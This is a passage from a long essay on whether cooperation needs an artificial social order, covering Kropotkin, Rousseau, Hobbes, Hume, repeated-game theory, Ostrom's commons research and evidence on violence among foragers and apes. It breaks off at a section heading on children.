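The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin built a political programme on the idea that society produces its own criminals. In *Law and Authority* (1886), he named "idleness, law and authority" as the main supports of crime. He thought that most laws protect private property, which he regarded as wealth that owners had taken from its producers, and that the rest mainly maintain the government, which in turn guards that property.

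Laws that protect people from violence play only a small part in this account. Kropotkin argued that most attacks on people are robberies, and that common ownership would remove the motive for them. Crimes of revenge or passion would remain, but he didn't expect them to become more frequent if the laws against them disappeared. He wanted custom and education to replace law, and people to treat an offender as a brother instead of sending him to prison.

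Kropotkin, in *Anarchism* (1897), added that punishment is so easy that it "dispenses us from thinking of the cause of crimes". This is a second way an order could preserve the threat it guards against. An authority that can hang a thief has less reason to find out why he stole, and if the cause remains, others will steal for the same reason.

Some of this is plausible. People who steal because they are hungry would presumably steal less if they had enough to eat. But common ownership wouldn't remove the temptation to take more than one's share or to let others do the work, and such free-riding is also antisocial. A commune that dealt with it by agreeing on a work rota and expelling shirkers would have created an artificial social order of its own.

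Crimes of passion are a problem for the origin claim. If they would be no more common without laws, it's hard to see how laws could produce them. An attack in a rage may not count as self-interest, so the claim could hold as worded, but the victim would still want protection. Kropotkin himself predicted some crime after the revolution, though not much.

Some critics of the state accept the need for authority. *Democracy and the State* argues that legitimate authorities could exist independently of the state and have enough sanctions to make people obey. It also argues that people need a state's protection largely because there are other states, and nothing smaller than a state can resist their concentrated power. Rousseau had similarly observed that once one society had formed, everyone else had to unite against it. He supposed that the resulting nations could kill more people in a day's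 fighting than had died by violence in whole centuries of the state of nature. Even if nobody's character changes, reasonable people will want an army once their neighbours have one, and they would take a serious risk by giving theirs up alone.

### Taylor's feedback loop

Michael Taylor's *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987) makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on guesses about the first humans. Taylor first argues from repeated games that people can sometimes cooperate without a state. In the last part of the book, he adds that relying on the state weakens habits of mutual help, and that people then cite the lack of those habits as a reason for having a state. He compares the state to an addictive drug because the more of it people have, the more they come to need.

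A village that has always kept its own night watch might go through the following steps:

1. The government sends paid constables, and the villagers stop patrolling.
2. They now need one another less, and have fewer chances to learn which of their neighbours are reliable.
3. Their willingness to help declines, as does their confidence that others will help, even in matters that have nothing to do with the constables.
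4. A river floods, and the villagers fail to organise a defence against it.
5. Everyone concludes that villagers can't look after themselves, so the government takes over flood defence too, and the process returns to step 2.

How far this goes depends on a quantity that somebody could in principle measure. Let *k* be the number of further tasks that neighbours abandon for each task the government takes over. Suppose that *k* is one half and the government begins with ten tasks. The neighbours abandon five more, the government picks those up, they abandon another two or three, and so on, until the government has twenty. The general formula, which is a simplification and not Taylor's own, is:

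final number of tasks = initial number / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.9, ten tasks become a hundred. If it is 1 or more, the process continues until the neighbours have nothing left to abandon. But *k* could also be negative, because people who feel safe may be more willing to help a stranger. The government would then end up with fewer than the ten tasks it started with.

If Taylor is right, voluntary help should decline after the state moves in. If the decline came first, the state may only have been responding to the effects of migration, trade or town life. The decline should also spread to other activities. Villagers who stop patrolling when the constables arrive may just be avoiding duplicated work, but if Taylor is right, they should also help each other less in a flood. The decline should last for a time if the constables leave, since villagers who resumed their patrols within a week would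 not have lost the habit. And people should respond to failures by wanting more government instead of trying to organise themselves.

The most useful comparison would be between similar villages that received constables at different times, for reasons unrelated to how well the neighbours got on. Experiments that introduce a fine and later withdraw it can test the middle of the loop on a small scale.

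The argument also weakens one of Hobbes's best pieces of evidence, that people turn on each other when a government collapses. These people have spent their lives under that government, so their behaviour may reflect lost habits of cooperation more than human nature. Hobbes and Taylor would both predict disorder in the first year, but over the next thirty years Hobbes would expect war to continue until some new power wins, whereas Taylor would expect cooperation to return, at least in small and stable communities.

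### A threat is dangerous whatever its origin

The obvious objection is that a motive can outlast the society that produced it, so people might still need an artificial social order. Rousseau agrees in another of his notes. He imagines his opponents asking whether we should destroy society and go back to live in the forests with the bears, and replies that men like him, whose passions have destroyed their original simplicity, can no longer do without laws and chiefs.

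A critic of the existing order can accept this and still think the threat's origins matter, because they affect the choice of remedy. If property law causes most theft, changing the law might prevent more harm than hiring constables, and at less cost. Origins also affect how much credit the present order deserves. A government that prevents a hundred robberies a year, but maintains the poverty that would have caused sixty of them, deserves credit for preventing only forty.

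The objection is therefore strong against abolishing government immediately, but much weaker against gradually reducing people's dependence on it. Taylor's comparison of government to a drug supports this conclusion, since an addict who stops suddenly may be in more danger than one who carries on.

### Who made the first bad institution?

Anyone who holds that people are good until bad institutions corrupt them has to explain where the first bad institution came from. Good people would not have wanted to make one, and there was no earlier one to corrupt them.

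Kropotkin traced law to a ruling class that wanted to make permanent the customs it had imposed for its own advantage. In his account, that class mixed these with useful customs that people would have followed anyway, so that a rule against stealing came with a rule about paying taxes. This may be a fair account of some legal codes, but it begins with rulers who are already exploiting others, so it doesn't explain how the exploitation began.

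Rousseau's better answer is that nobody needed to be wicked. Floods and earthquakes may have forced people together, and they may have learned to melt metal by watching a volcano. He says that without such accidents people might have stayed as they were for ever. Building a hut, dancing with the neighbours and storing extra food were harmless in themselves. In his view, people didn't scatter when life became unbearable because the change was slow, each generation was used to the conditions it grew up in, and a growing population would soon have filled the earth anyway.

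This avoids the regress, but Hobbes has a reply. Rousseau says natural man had his later faculties "in a potential form", so the capacity for *amour-propre* must have been there from the start. Even before huts, Rousseau's early humans had learned to fight one another for food when they had to. If ordinary people become rivals whenever they live close together and land is limited, Hobbes can say this is all he meant by calling the danger natural.

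The remaining dispute is over how many ways of living together produce dangerous rivalry. If nearly all of them do, calling the threat natural or social makes little practical difference. But if such rivalry arises only under specific institutions, such as private estates or wage labour, reformers could try to change them.

### Rousseau's own made order

Rousseau himself proposed an artificial order in *The Social Contract* (1762), seven years after the *Discourse*. He says his inquiry will proceed with "men being taken as they are and laws as they might be". The social order doesn't come from nature, he writes, so people must found it on conventions. He still denies that individuals are at war in the state of nature, because they have no lasting property and no settled relations with one another.

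Rousseau's reason for wanting an artificial order is therefore different from Hobbes's. At some point, Rousseau supposes, the obstacles to survival become too great for people to overcome alone, and the human race would die out if it didn't change its way of life. People then have to combine their strength and direct it together. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or aggressive. Innocent people might need agreed rules to build a dyke, so cooperation could need an artificial order even if society produced every antisocial motive.

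The terms of the agreement are surprisingly close to Hobbes's. Each person hands all their rights over to the whole community. Rousseau argues that if individuals kept some rights, there would be no common superior to settle disputes between them and the public. Everyone would judge their own case, and the state of nature would continue. The main difference is that the citizens themselves hold the power and act on what Rousseau calls the general will, which McCabe explains as the collective interest of the members. Unlike Hobbes, Rousseau also denies that conquest can found a legitimate order.

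Rousseau expected such an order to improve people as well as restrain them. In the chapter *The Civil State*, he writes that life under law replaces instinct with justice and ennobles people's feelings, although its abuses often leave people worse off than before. He had been gloomier about abuse in the *Discourse*, where he argued that the vices that make institutions necessary also make their abuse inevitable, and that a country where nobody evaded the laws or misused public office would need neither laws nor officials.

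This leaves Rousseau with the regress problem in reverse, because people can't write good laws without public spirit, and in his view they acquire it by living under good laws. Later in *The Social Contract*, he gives the task of writing the laws to an exceptional lawgiver who understands human passions but doesn't share them, and remarks that it would take gods to give laws to men.

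## The case that cooperation can arise without a designer or an enforcer

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that a small society could manage with neither a gifted lawgiver nor a sovereign. He agreed with Hobbes that greed endangers society, but held that only greed is strong enough to restrain greed, which it does once people notice that they will be richer if they leave one another's goods alone. *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), therefore sets aside the question of whether people are good or wicked. If self-interest is a virtue, virtue makes them sociable, and if it is a vice, "their vice has the same effect". On this view, the origin of destructive motives matters much less than Hobbes or Rousseau supposed.

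### Two men in a boat

Hume describes two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Each rows because he wants to cross and sees that the other is rowing. Hume calls this a convention, a sense of common interest that people express to one another and that leads them to follow a rule. He thinks property began in the same way. I leave your goods alone as long as you leave mine, and we both grow more confident in the rule as we learn how inconvenient it is to break. He says languages and money also developed gradually in this way.

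Hume calls such rules "artifice" because instinct doesn't supply them, but he thinks they developed gradually, without a designer.

Cooperation is easier to explain in the boat than in the orchard. In a table from the course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, each man most prefers that both row and least prefers to row alone. This is a stag hunt, and neither man is tempted to stop while the other rows, because he wouldn't get across. But a neighbour who raids the orchard while everyone else respects property goes home with the fruit. For Hume's argument to work, the raid has to leave him worse off later because his neighbours stop respecting his property in return. Hobbes had used a similar argument against the fool. Game theorists have since worked out how much the later loss has to matter.

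### How much the future has to count

Suppose the two neighbours play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every season, without knowing which season will be the last. Each season, a player earns *T* (4 points) for defecting on a cooperator, *R* (3) for mutual cooperation and *P* (1) for mutual defection. The weight a player gives to the next season relative to this one, *w*, combines patience with the chance that there will be a next season. If that chance is 90 per cent, and a point next season is worth 80 per cent of a point now, *w* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

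One neighbour follows a rule of *permanent retaliation*. She cooperates until he defects, and then defects for ever. He can compare two totals:

- If he always cooperates, he gets *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + …, which adds up to *R* / (1 − *w*).
- If he defects from the start, he gets *T* once and *P* ever after, which adds up to *T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that cooperating is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − *w*)*T* + *wP*, or

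*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the threshold for *w* is 1/3. If *w* is 1/2, cooperating is worth 6 points and defecting 5. If *w* is 1/4, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 4.3, so he raids.

Nobody has to enforce this arrangement. Once he has defected and expects permanent retaliation, defecting is the best each of them can do, so she loses nothing by carrying out her threat. The formula also reverses one of Hobbes's arguments, because a worse war gives neighbours more reason to avoid starting it. If mutual defection is as bad as Hobbes says, scored at −20 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 1/24.

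The players do need to recognise each other, remember what happened and expect to meet again. They also must not know which round is the last. If they know, both will defect in that round, because cooperating can't influence any later ones. Since defection in the last round is then certain, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. But they don't need goodwill or even a brain, and Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, applied the theory to bacteria as well as to senators.

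### Trusting first

The formula gives conditions under which cooperation can last, but it doesn't guarantee that cooperation will begin. Michael Taylor, who argued that the state weakens mutual help, devoted the central chapters of *The Possibility of Cooperation* to this problem. Taylor points out that two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to change.

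The alternative he studied most closely is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. If *w* is 0.9 and the payoff for being the only cooperator is 0, the totals for the whole repeated game are:

| | Other plays tit-for-tat | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
| **Always defect** | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

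Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Fear is 1 point and the loss from deserting a loyal partner is 17, so the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1/18. A player should try tit-for-tat if there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that the other will too, compared with the 95 per cent that Hobbes's frightened moderates needed.

The difference arises because a trusting player here risks only one bad season. Hobbes would object that someone murdered in the first round can't retaliate in the second. Axelrod explicitly assumes that no player can eliminate another or run away, which excludes the danger Hobbes considered most serious. The repeated-game argument is therefore much stronger for theft and shirking than for killing, unless the victim's relatives or allies can retaliate instead.

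### Tournaments and trenches

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the fourteen entries, and it won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which attracted sixty-two entries from six countries. Several tried to improve on tit-for-tat, but it won again. He attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily work out what it is doing. When he reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misreading the other player's last move, tit-for-tat still won.

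These victories depended partly on who entered. Axelrod proves that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough, since the best reply to someone who always defects is to defect. His more useful result is that cooperation can start with a few players. With his payoffs, in which *T* is 5, and with *w* at 0.9, a few tit-for-tat players can do better than the constant defectors around them if more than 1/21 of their dealings are with one another. So people can benefit from cooperating before their whole society agrees to do so.

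Axelrod's most striking historical case is the "live and let live" system of the First World War. Soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Axelrod cites an estimate by the historian Tony Ashworth that this happened in about a third of British divisions' periods in the trenches. The same small units faced each other for long stretches, so each side could expect the other to retaliate for an attack. Nobody designed the arrangement, and it went against the high commands' orders to fight.

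It wasn't quite a state of nature, though, because the armies fed and disciplined the men and kept them opposite the same enemy, which gave the two sides a shared future. Cooperation between two parties may also be unwelcome to others, as it was to the generals here and as it is to customers when two firms quietly agree to keep prices high.

Trade is another example. In *Is Leviathan Required for a Peaceful Order?*, the economist de Jasay objects to Hobbes that when two people want the same thing, one can buy it from the other. He says long-distance trade between Venice and Egypt, and between Scandinavia and the Black Sea, went on with little or no law to protect it. But a buyer who could easily overpower the seller has less reason to pay. De Jasay allows for this by counting the costs of attack and defence, so he can accept that some wars occur while denying that war is the usual result.

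### From two neighbours to a thousand

In Hume's *Of the origin of government*, two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can tell what the other is thinking and sees that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his share. A thousand people can't do this, Hume says, because they would struggle to agree on a plan, and each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

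Taylor's analysis helps to locate the difficulty. Suppose *N* villagers decide each year whether to help maintain a drain. Helping costs a villager 1 point and produces *r* points of benefit, which the whole village shares equally. If *r* is more than 1 but less than *N*, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each villager helps only as long as all the others helped the year before. Cooperation can then last if

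*w* ≥ (*N* − *r*) / ((*N* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 5, the threshold is 0.11 for ten villagers and 0.19 for a hundred, and it stays below 0.2 however large the village becomes. People in a big village therefore don't need to be much more patient than people in a small one.

Without an enforcer, cooperation in a large group requires people to be almost perfectly reliable. If all the villagers would keep helping despite one shirker, each could shirk without consequences, so at least some must be ready to stop when a single person does. But then one lapse can end the arrangement. If each villager has a 1 per cent chance of failing to turn up in a given year, ten villagers get through the year without a lapse about 90 per cent of the time, and a hundred only 37 per cent. Villagers also have to know how many people helped, and Taylor considers the difficulty of monitoring the main reason why cooperation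 is less likely in large groups. Retaliation is also clumsier in a group, because a villager who stops helping to punish a shirker also punishes everyone who did the work.

A smaller group can sometimes maintain the drain for everyone. With a hundred villagers, *r* = 5 and *w* = 0.9, Taylor's conditions allow twenty-three people to keep working while the other seventy-seven never help. Each worker gains 0.15 points a year and each idler gains 1.15. Everyone would rather be an idler, so the villagers face a game of Chicken over who has to work. Taylor admits that its outcome is hard to predict.

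Another of Hume's reasons for doubting that large societies can cooperate without an enforcer is that people prefer a trivial advantage now to a much greater one later. In the terms used above, their *w* may be too low. His remedy is to appoint magistrates who have an immediate interest in justice and can make others observe it. Taylor agrees that groups of intermediate size usually need sanctions beyond the threat to stop cooperating, but argues that no central authority has to impose them.

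### Covenants and swords

Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues Walker and Gardner tested this claim in a laboratory. They studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and pastures, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others.

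Eight players repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The shared resource paid well at first, but each extra token reduced the return for everybody, so the group did best if all its members held back. In some sessions the players could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others they could pay a fee to fine another player. Some groups could do both, and could decide for themselves whether to adopt fines. The results below are for players with large endowments, and give the group's net yield from the resource as a percentage of the maximum:

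| | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| **No talking or fines** | 21 | 21 |
| **One discussion** | 55 | 55 |
| **Repeated discussion** | 73 | 73 |
| **Fines alone** | 37 | 9 |
| **One discussion, with fines the players chose** | 93 | 90 |

Players who could fine each other but had no agreement ended up worse off than players without fines, because they spent more on punishment than they gained from restraint. Agreements alone worked far better than Hobbes would have expected. The groups that did best agreed on both a plan and penalties for breaking it, and they needed to spend very little on punishment.

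Neither Hobbes nor the theory of repeated games easily explains why talking alone worked. A purely self-interested player can break a promise without penalty, so discussion should change little. Many players apparently kept their word for reasons other than self-interest. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can cooperate without an outside enforcer than that selfish people can.

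Taylor distrusted laboratory studies of cooperation because they are short and the stakes are usually too small. A follower of Hobbes could add that the experimenter acted as a sovereign in the background. Players could overuse the resource, but they couldn't steal each other's earnings, refuse to pay a fine or hit the person who imposed it.

### How a commons governs itself

Ostrom also studied real fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. The scientific background to her Nobel Prize (2009) reports that users often managed these resources better than standard theories predicted, and that she could explain some of their institutions as equilibria of repeated games. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed, and identified eight principles common to the lasting ones:

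1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
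7. The government respects the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

Several of these principles supply what the repeated-game argument requires. Clear boundaries and monitoring help people recognise one another and find out who cheated. Nesting keeps each group small. Gradual penalties prevent a single lapse from ending cooperation, since a villager who misses a day's work pays a small fine and the village keeps the drain open.

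In Törbel, a Swiss village that Ostrom discusses, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this easily because they could see how many cows each household had kept alive. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them.

The principles describe what successful cases had in common, so a village that adopts them may still fail. They also don't establish how large such a group can become. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* lists the effects of group size and of differences among members as two major remaining theoretical puzzles.

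### Hobbes's reply

A follower of Hobbes can point out that many of these commons lie inside states. Ostrom's seventh principle assumes a government that could interfere but chooses not to. Some of her cases relied on government more directly. Groundwater users near Los Angeles, for example, went to court to make their limits binding. Even where officials never visit, a fisherman may be willing to fine his neighbour only because he knows the police would investigate if the neighbour killed him.

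This is a fair objection, but a distant state doesn't explain why one village maintains its pasture while another under the same government ruins it. The blog post *Hobbes an institutionalist?* treats the evidence of cooperation without a state as a "friendly amendment" to Hobbes, and adds that he probably wouldn't have accepted it. Societies with no state are a better test of how much a state in the background matters.

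Protection from outsiders is a harder problem. Villagers who can fine one another for grazing too many cows may be helpless against an army. In *Of the source of allegiance*, Hume says that government first arose from war between societies, because people who lived peacefully together needed a captain when they fought their neighbours. In his account, the captain's authority lapses when peace returns, but people learn from it what government can do, and they turn to it again once they have enough wealth to quarrel over.

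A follower of Hobbes can also say that the fines and monitors in these villages come from rules that people made, and this seems right. The people of Törbel adopted their winter-feeding rule on purpose and gave someone the job of enforcing it, so it was an artificial social order.

### Made order and central order

Hobbes's commonwealth is a made order and also a central one, in that a single authority above the participants upholds the rules. An order can have either of these features without the other.

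| | A central authority upholds the rules | The participants uphold the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberately made** | Hobbes's commonwealth | Törbel's pasture rules |
| **Grown from people's dealings** | Much of the common law | Trench truces, Hume's rowers |

Ostrom's evidence counts against the view that cooperation needs a central order. But most of the lasting commons she studied have an artificial order, so a defender of the view that cooperation needs one could cite them as support. The repeated-game argument explains cooperation without either a central or an artificial order, though it is convincing mainly for pairs and small, stable groups whose members can watch one another and survive a betrayal. Even with those limits, it is enough to refute the claim that lasting cooperation always requires an artificial social order.

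Hume thinks no society can last without rules about possession, exchange and promises, but that these rules can grow by convention. He thinks a small, poor society can keep them without a government, but a large, rich one can't. In his example, a thousand neighbours need magistrates to drain their meadow, even though none of them is especially wicked.

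## Violence and selfishness where there are no formal institutions

Hume could leave open whether people are wicked by nature, but the claim that destructive self-interest arises only from social institutions (the origin claim) depends on the answer. Researchers have looked for evidence in foraging societies, apes and small children.

Every known human group has norms, which are institutions, so nobody can refute the claim by finding such self-interest among people with no institutions. A version limited to formal institutions is easier to test, because it is false if people with no laws, courts or officials rob and kill one another for their own ends.

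Other evidence can weaken the strict claim without refuting it. If apes kill for territory, a social animal can be destructive without laws or customs, though humans might differ from apes. If three-year-olds keep all the sweets for themselves, society is less likely to have taught them to, though they have already lived in it for three years. A peaceful people without laws wouldn't prove the claim, because they might have the same dangerous motives as everyone else but control them well.

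### Life without courts

Anthropologists use "small-scale societies" to mean foragers, herders and small farming communities with simple tools, little wealth and no formal institutions. Humans and their ancestors lived in broadly similar conditions for more than 99 per cent of the history of the genus *Homo*. These societies are the closest real examples of a state of nature, but they look little like what Hobbes or Rousseau described.

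Researchers made about 50,000 spot observations of 608 Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, and found that they spent only 2.4 daylight hours a day alone. This is evidence against both philosophers' view that natural life was solitary. Foragers also depend on one another for food, so Rousseau's natural man, who needs nobody, probably never existed. Men and women divide the work, grandparents help feed their grandchildren, and families cooperate with people who aren't relatives.

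Economists and anthropologists have run experiments in many such societies, asking people to divide money with someone anonymous. The results vary widely, but every population studied includes some purely selfish people as well as others who are generous or spiteful. This fits Hobbes's mixture of moderates and dominators better than the view that people become selfish only under courts and property law.

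People in small-scale societies also expect antisocial behaviour. The Aka, who forage in the Central African Republic, count fighting, refusing to share, and stealing food or spouses among the worst things one person can do to another. Neighbours usually respond to an offence with criticism, mockery or exclusion, and keep violence for extreme cases such as murder. When two people quarrel, a third may mediate, or one of the two may move to another camp, much as Rousseau imagined.

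The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers are equal because they band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, not because they lack competitive instincts. Hobbes saw that the weak can band together against the strong, but he treated this as a source of danger, whereas Boehm's foragers use it to keep order. If Boehm is right, we can infer little from a peaceful camp about what its members would do if nobody were watching.

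Some foragers could catch and store more food than they needed. They defended their surplus and passed it on to their children, and a few of their societies had ranks and slaves. This fits Rousseau's suspicion of stored provisions quite well, but it also means people can establish property and slavery by custom, before anyone writes a law.

### How often foragers kill

*Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) estimates how many early foragers died in war. *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) examines every killing reported in the main ethnographies of a sample of nomadic foragers, and concludes that such people are not particularly warlike.

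| | Bowles | Fry and Söderberg |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources | Ethnographies of 21 societies |
| **Foragers included** | Nomadic and settled | Nomadic only |
| **Measure** | War deaths as a share of all deaths | Killings between groups as a share of all killings |
| **Result** | 14% on average, ranging from 0 to 46% | 34%, or 15% without the Tiwi of Australia |

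Fry and Söderberg found 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi. Half of the 148 were personal. Men killed rivals over a woman, relatives took revenge on a particular killer, and people died in quarrels over insults or stolen honey. Only two events arose from disputes between groups over borders or resources. Where the ethnographies make clear who killed whom, 55 per cent of the events had one killer and one victim.

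The origin claim hardly depends on whether these deaths count as war, though the distinction matters a great deal to the study of war. A man who kills a rival to get his wife commits an antisocial act, whether he acts alone or with relatives. Even Fry and Söderberg, who defend the more peaceful view, found killings in 18 of their 21 societies.

The reported motives of insults, jealousy and revenge also count against the view that scarcity drives most violence. They are closer to what Hobbes called glory than to competition for goods. They could also support Rousseau, who thought people grew cruel over insults when they had huts and neighbours but no laws.

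Bowles was interested in war for a different reason. He wanted to know whether it could have made people more altruistic towards their own group. In his model, two groups sometimes fight, the loser disappears and the winner doubles in size. Altruists have fewer children than their selfish companions, but a group with more altruists is more likely to win. Rearranged, his condition says that altruism spreads if its cost to the altruist is less than

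2*qs* × [*g* / (1 − *g*) + 1/*n*]

Here *q* is the chance that a group fights in a given generation, *s* is how strongly the share of altruists affects its chance of winning, *g* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups instead of within them, and *n* is the size of the group. With illustrative values of 0.25, 1, 0.05 and 30, altruism can spread even if it reduces an altruist's offspring by about 4 per cent of the average number. If groups never fight, *q* is zero and altruism that reduces offspring can't spread in this way. Bowles concluded that early war was deadly enough for the effect to be large. The raids that support Hobbes's view of outsiders may therefore also help to explain why people cooperate so readily within their own group.

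### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement arises because Fry and Söderberg measure deaths in raids as a share of killings, while Bowles measures them as a share of all deaths. Suppose that in one society 40 of every 1,000 deaths are killings, and 20 of those happen in raids. Raids then account for half of the killings but only 2 per cent of all deaths. In a more violent society, 400 of every 1,000 deaths are killings, and 140 of those happen in raids, so raids account for 35 per cent of the killings and 14 per cent of all deaths. The less violent society therefore looks more warlike on Fry and Söderberg's measure but less warlike on Bowles's.

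Fry and Söderberg treat the Tiwi as exceptionally violent, but Bowles (2013) pointed out in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* that he had attributed 10 per cent of Tiwi deaths to war, which is below his average. Leaving them out would therefore raise the average.

The two sides also disagree about which killings and societies to count. Bowles counts a killing as war if several members of one group attack someone from another, whatever their reasons. Fry and Söderberg class many revenge killings as personal or as family feuds. They also left out settled foragers, some of whom fought a great deal. Bowles argues that settled foragers were common before farmers took over the best land. He adds that all the societies in Fry and Söderberg's sample were at least formally under a state when ethnographers studied them, and that states suppress raiding.

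Glowacki (2024) makes a more damaging criticism in *The controversial origins of war and peace*: Fry and Söderberg counted no deaths when an ethnographer described raids without saying how many people died. They recorded no killings between groups for the Yukaghir of Siberia, although the ethnography they used describes sentries, attacks on camps and captured girls. Glowacki calculates that including 13 cases Fry and Söderberg left out raises the share of killings between groups from 34 to 43 per cent. The anthropologist Raymond Hames dropped unclear cases in his reanalysis and put the share at 51 per cent.

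Bowles's figures may instead be too high. He could use only societies with enough records of deaths in war, and people probably record these deaths more carefully where they are common. Fry and Söderberg also object that he included killings by ranchers and settlers. Bowles replies that this affects two of his 23 estimates, and that without them the average falls only from 14 to 13 per cent.

*Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* compares skeletal data on all violent injuries with ethnographic data on deaths alone. Two equally violent societies would therefore appear to have different rates if one were measured from skeletons and the other from ethnographies.

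### Living foragers and early humans

Even perfect figures for recent foragers might be a poor guide to people 50,000 years ago. Many of the foragers anthropologists studied in the twentieth century lived beside farmers or inside states. Glowacki notes that some of the Mbuti, in central Africa, got 60 per cent of their calories by trading with farming neighbours, and that many !Kung men of southern Africa had herded cattle. The Semai of Malaysia are famously peaceful, but they also seem to fear the stronger peoples around them. Contact can also bias the evidence the other way, because colonists and traders sometimes stir up violence.

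The phrase "state of nature" adds to the confusion by suggesting that people without formal institutions are closer to nature than anyone else. *Myths About the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies* (2024) points out that most researchers now regard all human societies as equally artificial and equally natural.

Archaeologists can look further back, but not very far. Africa has only about a dozen informative sites with human remains from a period of nearly 200,000 years, and these mostly contain teeth and fragments of bone. Some writers infer from the lack of clear evidence of earlier war that war began about 10,000 years ago. Glowacki replies that we also lack skeletal evidence of deaths from childbirth and animal attacks in this period, and nobody doubts that such deaths occurred.

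Two of the oldest useful cemeteries in Bowles's data are near each other in Nubia, in the Nile Valley, and both are between 12,000 and 14,000 years old. He attributes 46 per cent of adult deaths to war at one and 3 per cent at the other. Neither human nature nor the state can explain the difference, since the people were of the same species and no states existed yet.

On the Atacama coast of Chile, people lived by fishing, hunting and gathering for about 10,000 years without a strong central power. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* reports injuries from violence throughout this period, apparently from fights within local groups, and suggests that the lack of central power explains them, as Hobbes would have. But lethal violence increased sharply partway through the period, and central power was absent throughout, so some other change must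 have caused the increase.

Glowacki concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming. Foragers in southern Africa exchanged eggshell beads across more than 3,000 kilometres, beginning about 50,000 years ago. The Andaman Islanders raided one another's camps at dawn, but they also had a ceremony for ending feuds, in which the two sides expressed their anger, wept together and exchanged weapons.

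### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees have no property law, but males at Ngogo in Uganda killed members of neighbouring communities and took over their territory. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) found in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* that the females at Ngogo then became more fertile and more of their infants survived. The killing thus helped the attackers' community reproduce.

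The Ngogo community later split in two, and members of one group began killing members of the other. By April 2026, seven adult males and 17 infants were known to have been killed (Hindustan Times, *Animals in combat mode*, 2026). Many people have compared this with a human civil war, but John Mitani, who has studied these chimpanzees since 1995, interprets it differently (Dunn, *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, 2026). Human interference doesn't seem to explain such killings, since Glowacki cites data from all the long-term study sites that show no link between chimpanzee aggression and feeding by people or habitat changes.

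Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and their communities often meet peacefully, groom one another and share food. Until recently, nobody had clearly documented a killing between groups. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to one. In August 2024, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, four females and a male from one community attacked a mother from another. Her 52-day-old infant ended up with the attackers' community. An adolescent male dragged and dropped the infant, but an adult female then carried her and apparently tried to nurse her. The infant died the next day. The researchers think her death was a by-product of the attack, and they caution that this is a single case.

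In everyday life, bonobos may be no gentler than chimpanzees. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, recorded more than 3,000 acts of aggression among 189 apes in 22 zoo groups. They found no clear difference between the species in the overall rate, though female bonobos attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did. But zoo apes don't have to defend a territory, so the study can't show how they would treat neighbours. Studies of wild apes have produced conflicting results. In one, male bonobos were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees, while another found more physical aggression among the chimpanzees.

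How often primates squabble is a poor predictor of how often they kill. *Origins of violence* compares many primate species and finds that different kinds of lethal aggression evolved together, while mild aggression evolved separately. Bonobos can therefore quarrel as much as chimpanzees and still kill far less.

The apes show that lethal self-interest doesn't require human institutions, but not how much of it humans inherited. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees and bonobos between six and nine million years ago. Those two species separated from each other only about two million years ago and already treat their neighbours very differently. Researchers often explain this difference by food, which is more evenly spread in bonobo forests, and by alliances of female bonobos that keep males in check. Rousseau also thought that peace depended on being able to find food elsewhere.

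### Children who help and keep the sweets

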